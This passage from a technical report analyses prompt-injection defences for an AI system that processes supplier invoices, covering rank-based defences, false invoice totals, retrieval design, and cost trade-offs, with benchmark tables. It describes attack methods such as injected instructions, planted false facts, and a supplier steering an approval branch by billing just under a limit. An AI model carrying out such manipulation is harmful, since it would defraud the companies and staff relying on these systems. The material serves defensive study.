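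Shkolnikov proves that lower-ranked text can't change the operation or authorise an action. A program checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found no exceptions, and a short mathematical argument extends the result to longer chains of processing. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds even for one that obeys every injection, but each text must be given the right rank. If an employee pastes an invoice into a request, a system with only these four ranks would treat the supplier's words as the employee's. Shkolnikov describes another version with a separate, lower rank for pasted data.

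The proof covers only the system's actions, not the text of its answers. To protect the answers, the model first rewrites each lower-ranked text as plain statements without commands, then answers from the rewritten versions, each marked with its rank. Shkolnikov could only test this protection empirically, on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model.

| Test | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
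| Injected instructions resisted | 27% | 94% |
| False facts kept out of the answer | 67% | 82% |
| Higher-ranked source followed when two conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Ordinary tasks done well | 77% | 73% |

The rate for injected instructions fell from 94% to 87% when another model adapted its attacks to the defence. The attacks that got through changed only the answer. In one case, a request to summarise the relationship between two characters produced a haiku.

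The last row suggests a small loss of quality, but the difference is one task out of 30. The result for false facts is also weak, and Shkolnikov says the improvement could be due to chance. Even with the defence, about one planted fact in six appeared in the answer.

The third row is the most useful for the mailbox. If the company ranks its own bank records above suppliers' invoices, an employee who asks for the toner supplier's account should get the recorded number even when an invoice gives a different one. In the test, the system followed the higher-ranked source in all 40 conflicts. Ranking doesn't help when the invoice is the only source, as it usually is for the amount owed.

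### A false total that counts as valid data

If the toner supplier delivers goods worth $1,000 but sends an invoice for $1,900, Prism would have nothing to correct, because the number is the same on the page and in the extracted text. The invoice contains no instruction, and a model that reads it correctly will report $1,900.

Each of the designs lets this number through as data. A compiled function extracts it correctly, and it would pass a type check like the shopping agent's because it is a valid decimal number. Shkolnikov's monitor checks whether the employee had the authority to request a payment, and the employee did. Chow and colleagues call this kind of attack "outcome manipulation" and place it outside Baya's scope.

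CaMeL's labels do at least record that the number came from a supplier. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule that blocks any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. In the mailbox, the rule would block every payment based on an invoice until a person confirmed the amount. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that works similarly. If a request needs a security-critical value that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it while making the plan. Asking helps only if the employee finds the amount somewhere other than the invoice.

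A supplier can also use the total to control which steps of the plan run. Many companies don't require approval for small bills. If the limit is $500, a plan may have one branch for bills below it and another for the rest, so a supplier can choose the branch by writing $499. The labels may not show this. Suppose the program first sets "approval needed" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the total is $500 or more. For a bill of $499, the second step never runs, so "no" keeps its original trusted label even though the supplier's number determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies, and that their own version inherits the problem.

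Accountants had an answer to false totals long before language models. They compare the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. Ordinary code can do this if both records are out of the supplier's reach. Let T be the total on the invoice, pᵢ the agreed price of item i, qᵢ the quantity that the warehouse received, and τ a small tolerance for things like rounding. The system drafts the payment only if

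T ≤ (1 + τ) × Σᵢ pᵢ × qᵢ

With a tolerance of 2%, the toner supplier could bill at most $1,020 for goods worth $1,000, whatever it wrote on the invoice and however badly the model read it. The check doesn't work for a bill without an order, such as one for an emergency plumber, so someone who knows what work was done has to approve the amount.

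## What do the safer choices cost in accuracy, speed and money?

Some safer designs save money, and others make a system less effective. Compiling a filter into ordinary code cut the number of model calls, whereas CaMeL made agents fail at more of their ordinary tasks. Some developers of coding tools chose the simpler search component because they thought it worked better.

### Why Claude Code dropped its index

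Claude Code has to find the relevant parts of a software project that may contain thousands of files. Early versions used dense retrieval, with an off-the-shelf encoder and a local database of embeddings. The tool now uses what Anthropic calls agentic search. The model picks a word or pattern, the search program grep returns every line that contains it, and the model reads the results and decides what to look for next. Grep is deterministic and needs no index.

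Boris Cherny, who created the tool, gave the reasons in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from May 2025. Agentic search did better than everything else his team tried "by a lot", though he said this judgement rested on "mostly vibes" and some internal benchmarks. An index also goes out of date as programmers change the code, and it has to be stored somewhere that an intruder might break into. Agentic search was slower and used more tokens. *agentic search*, a post on Vadim's blog, quotes Cherny as writing that the method is also simpler and "doesn't have the same issues around security, privacy, staleness ...".

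Cherny's security argument is about theft, because an index is a second copy of sensitive code and embedding inversion can recover some of the text from it. Dropping the index doesn't prevent poisoning, since grep returns a hostile comment in a source file as readily as a vector search does.

Cline's developers came to the same view about search. jxnl.co's *why i stopped using rag for coding agents and you should too* (2025) quotes one of them as "actively anti-RAG" for coding agents.

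### Grep against vector search on 116 questions

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 116 questions about long chat histories, such as what a user had said they preferred or how much time had passed between two events. Each agent could search with grep or with embeddings and a reranker, but not both. The researchers tested ten pairings of five models with four agent systems (their own Chronos and the commercial tools Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI). The table gives the share of correct answers for six of the pairings.

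| Agent system and model | Results placed in the prompt: grep / vector | Results saved to a file: grep / vector |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% / 83.6% | 80.2% / 81.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7% / 75.0% | 68.1% / 79.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.2% / 44.0% | 37.1% / 32.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 93.1% / 75.9% | 55.2% / 67.2% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% / 75.0% | 81.0% / 82.8% |
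| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.1% / 67.2% | 68.1% / 74.1% |

When the results went straight into the prompt, grep scored higher than vector search in all ten pairs. When the model had to open a file to read them, vector search scored higher in five. GPT-5.4's score with grep fell by 38 percentage points on the same chat histories. The software around the model evidently matters about as much as the kind of search.

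Grep's lead over vector search is also less certain than its ten wins out of ten suggest. Chronos gave its agents 15 vector search results before they started, so its grep runs also relied on embeddings. The commercial tools are a cleaner test, but their results were unstable. In a second experiment, Sen and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant chat. The runs that included all of it should have reproduced the first experiment, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 94.0% with grep, compared with 76.7% the first time. That difference is larger than eight of the ten gaps between grep and vector search.

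The questions probably suited grep, because many of the answers were exact dates, counts or names. Searching the mailbox for an invoice number is a similar task, but searching it for complaints about late payment is different because suppliers can word them in many ways.

### Finding code in real projects

*CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods without an agent. The easier part of the benchmark is ordinary code search, such as matching a description to a short piece of code. In a harder part, the query is a real bug report or feature request, and the search has to find the code that programmers changed in response. This part has 5,061 requests from 632 projects. The researchers also had a model rewrite the requests in the shorter style people use with coding assistants. The scores are nDCG, from 0 to 1.

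| Search method | Ordinary code search | Code to change | Code to change, short requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| BGE-M3, an encoder | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| The same, trained on past code changes | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Without extra training, the Qwen encoder's lead over BM25 shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 on real projects, and to 0.03 with short requests. A developer who tried an off-the-shelf index on a large project could easily have been disappointed, as Cherny was. But good encoders still beat keyword search, and training on similar material widened their lead again. Zhang and colleagues allowed one search per request, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well an agent would do after a dozen grep searches.

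In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (August 2026) compared two agent designs by asking four models 720 questions each about 15 Python projects. In one design, a single agent searched a vector index and could also open files. In the other, a planning agent sent a second agent to explore the project with grep and similar tools and report back. The index design answered 65.2% of questions correctly at a cost of $0.32 per correct answer, compared with 46.2% at $0.74 for the grep design.

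The gap was 50 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and between 6 and 11 for the other three models. Only the grep design had a second agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grep. Failures in the hand-off between the two agents caused 414 of that design's 990 outright failures. Without them it would have failed on 20% of questions, compared with 22% for the index design, although some of those 414 questions would probably have gone wrong for another reason. The study is therefore better evidence against splitting the work between two agents than against grep.

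It also used fixed copies of the projects, so the index never went out of date. Building the index cost less than a dollar for all 15 projects. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues point out that the software needed to detect every change and update the index costs more.

### Tokens, synonyms and commercial interests

Critics of grep usually say it wastes tokens and misses synonyms. In Zilliz's *Why I’m Against Claude Code’s Grep-Only Retrieval?*, a developer describes waiting five minutes for Claude Code to find ten useful lines of code among 500 irrelevant ones. If the code uses a different word from the search, an agent can try again with another word, but each attempt takes time and adds text to the prompt. Zilliz reports that its own vector search plugin cut token use by more than 40% without missing more of the relevant code.

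Zilliz sells the vector database that the plugin uses. Rogut (2026), in *RAG is dead, right??*, makes a similar case, describing embeddings as "cached compute" because a company pays to process its text once and then reuses the result. Rogut cites a finding by Cursor, a rival coding tool, that semantic search improved answer accuracy by an average of 12.5%. Rogut works for turbopuffer, another database company. Cursor stores its code index with turbopuffer, according to AI Engineer (2026), the conference where Rogut spoke. Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest because it sells tokens.

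More independent measurements confirm that repeated searching is expensive but suggest it can be worth the money. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), an agent that searched company-style documents in several steps used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on one benchmark and 7.8 times as many on a set of financial filings. On the first benchmark, the multi-step search raised the share of relevant documents that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first from 8% to 50%.

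An agent may not need an index when the request already includes the location of the relevant information. CNCF's *benchmarking ai agent retrieval strategies on kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes agents that had both an index and a full copy of the code. When a bug report named specific files, the agents skipped the index until the tester required them to use it. Similarly, when an employee asks about invoice 20417, the invoice number is the best search term.

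### More reading for the model that holds the tools

Replacing the encoder with agentic search removes a model that could only return numbers. The model that chooses the searches then has to sort through the raw results, and in Claude Code that model can also edit files and run commands. Like removing the classifier from the mailbox, this change shifts the risky reading to the model that can do the most.

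The grep design can use far more input than the index design. With the model Qwen3-235B, the August study measured 761,000 input tokens per question for grep and 34,000 for the index. Much of the grep figure is probably the same text sent again at each step, so the agents didn't read 22 times as much new material. But reading more passages does raise the chance of reading a hostile one. If one passage in a thousand is hostile and the model reads passages at random, its chance of reading at least one hostile passage rises from 0.5% with five passages to 4.9% with fifty. The chance would be higher if an attacker filled an invoice with likely search words.

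A company could have a second model, which can read but not act, do the searching. The grep design in the August study worked roughly this way, though it was meant to keep irrelevant text out of the main model's prompt. When the hand-off failed, the system still gave a fluent, confident answer 91% of the time. The second model also reported back in ordinary sentences, which could carry an injected instruction.

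For the mailbox, a fixed BM25 search is probably a better replacement for the encoder than an agent with grep. It can return five passages, as much text as dense retrieval would, so the generator reads no more than before. It is also fast. *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026) measured less than 10 milliseconds for a BM25 search, while a reranker took 815 milliseconds and about 12.8 GB of graphics memory. The search would fail on some questions whose wording doesn't match the invoices, and an attacker could still copy the wording of a predictable question.

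### Why systems keep extracting text

The safer way to process documents is often the more expensive one. Li's timings fit the earlier estimate that text extraction is about a hundred times cheaper than reading page images. The common extractor markitdown took 63 milliseconds per document, while Prism's rendering step took about 12 seconds. At those speeds, 100,000 documents would take less than two hours as text and about two weeks as images. Prism does this work twice for each page, so a simpler image system might take half as long. The ratio in a company's bill could differ, since a model still has to read the extracted text.

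The difference in cost grows with document length because every page adds another image. Extracted text is also easier to split into passages and index. This helps explain why the mismatch between what people see and what models read persists, even though developers know how to fix it. The provider would have to pay for images on every file to protect only the users who receive a misleading one.

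Paying to process images does seem to protect against attacks. Li tested the five Office attacks on the document application Notion, which lets users choose the model. All the models started from extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only that text, and the attacks misled each of them in all 50 trials. Grok 4.6 also used a vision-language model to read the rendered document, and the attacks never misled it.

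A system can avoid most of the delay by rendering only the files that need it. In Li's sample of real documents, about 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word files contained text boxes or drawings whose position can't be determined from the file alone. Rendering only those files, at 12 seconds each, would add an average of about half a second per spreadsheet and 2.5 seconds per Word file. This wouldn't help with PDFs or most presentations.

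### Better summaries and easier hijacking

A company might also hope to make its system safer by using a less capable model. Suri and McCrae (2025) found some support for this in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They tested JATMO, a defence that takes a model not trained to follow instructions and trains it for a single task. The resulting model is meant to treat a command in its input as more text to process.

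The task was to summarise three customer reviews of beauty products. Suri and McCrae trained three small models this way, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions. They then attacked each model with 72 prompts that told it to add the word "pwned" and 72 that told it to reveal the date. They measured summary quality with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the wording matches a reference summary.

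| Model | Summary score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100% |

The models that summarised better were also easier to hijack. But the comparison covered only four models, and GPT-3.5 differed from the others in size and earlier training. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries, so a high score partly means that a model writes like GPT-3.5. Without GPT-3.5, the only evidence for the pattern is three models with fairly poor scores.

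Newer models don't fit the pattern well. Willison (2026) quotes Cherny in July calling Claude Opus 5, then a new and more capable model, Anthropic's "least prompt injectable model yet". Developers now train their models specifically to resist injection, which nobody had done for the models in this study. But the larger models in the reranking experiments were generally easier to manipulate, so capability alone is a poor guide to safety. Training a small model for one job is more relevant to the mailbox. It prevented most of the successful attacks, although even in the best case about one attack in ten still worked. The company would have to decide whether summaries from such a model were good enough.

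### A worked choice for 100,000 messages a month

Suppose the mailbox receives 100,000 messages a month and the company is considering three designs. In the first, a model reads every message. In the other two, fixed rules handle familiar invoice layouts, and either a model or an employee reads the rest. The model's token prices and its failure rate under attack come from published sources. All other figures below are assumptions.

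- **Exceptions:** The rules can't handle 20% of messages.
- **Model:** Each message takes 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At the prices Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues list for Gemini 3 Flash, $0.50 and $3.00 per million, this comes to $0.0024.
- **Staff:** An employee spends two minutes on each exception, at $30 an hour. This comes to $1.
- **Rules:** Maintaining them costs $2,000 a month.
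- **Ordinary mistakes:** The model and the staff each get 1% of messages wrong, and the rules get 0.1% wrong. Each mistake costs $10 to correct.
- **Fraud:** Ten messages a month are hostile, and each success costs $20,000. The model lets 2.4% of them succeed, the lowest rate in PromptArmor's test of office agents, and the staff let 1% succeed.

| Monthly cost | Model reads everything | Rules, then model | Rules, then staff |
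|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | $240 | $48 | $20,000 |
| Maintaining the rules | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Ordinary mistakes | $10,000 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Fraud | $4,800 | $4,800 | $2,000 |
| Total | $15,040 | $9,648 | $26,800 |

The rules don't reduce the fraud losses in the second design, even though the model reads only a fifth of the messages. An attacker can choose a layout that the rules don't recognise, so the table is based on the assumption that every hostile message reaches the model.

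Applying rules first and sending the exceptions to a model is the cheapest option here because it makes fewer ordinary mistakes. It saves only $192 on tokens, far less than the rules cost to maintain, so the advantage disappears if the model gets less than about 0.33% of messages wrong. The company can measure that rate by running the model on last year's invoices. Reading the exceptions as page images wouldn't change the choice between the model and the staff. Even if it made the model a hundred times more expensive, the reading would cost $4,800, less than a quarter of what the staff cost.

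The choice between the model and the staff depends mainly on how often hostile messages fool the model. If p is that rate, the two designs cost the same when

$4,848 + 10 × p × $20,000 = $26,800

This gives p ≈ 11%. Several leading models had higher rates in PromptArmor's test, and Claude Fable 5.2 was close, at 10.0%. At Muse Wonder's 15.2%, the design with a model would cost about $35,000 a month. Even at the original 2.4%, staff would become the cheaper choice if hostile messages rose from ten to about 71 a month, and the company can't reliably predict how many it will receive.

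Even 11% may be an optimistic estimate if the system pays whatever account is printed on the invoice. PromptArmor tested attacks on agents, but a plain false account number would misdirect the payment whenever the model read it correctly.

The company can avoid depending on p by keeping the second design and adding a check in ordinary code. The code compares each account number with the company's own records and sends every new or changed one to an employee, who phones the supplier on a number already on file. Suppose the employee makes 500 ten-minute calls a month, which cost $2,500. If all ten hostile messages contain a new account number and the employee misses 1% of them, fraud costs $2,000. The total is $9,348, slightly less than before, and it stays the same whether the model would be fooled 2% of the time or every time.
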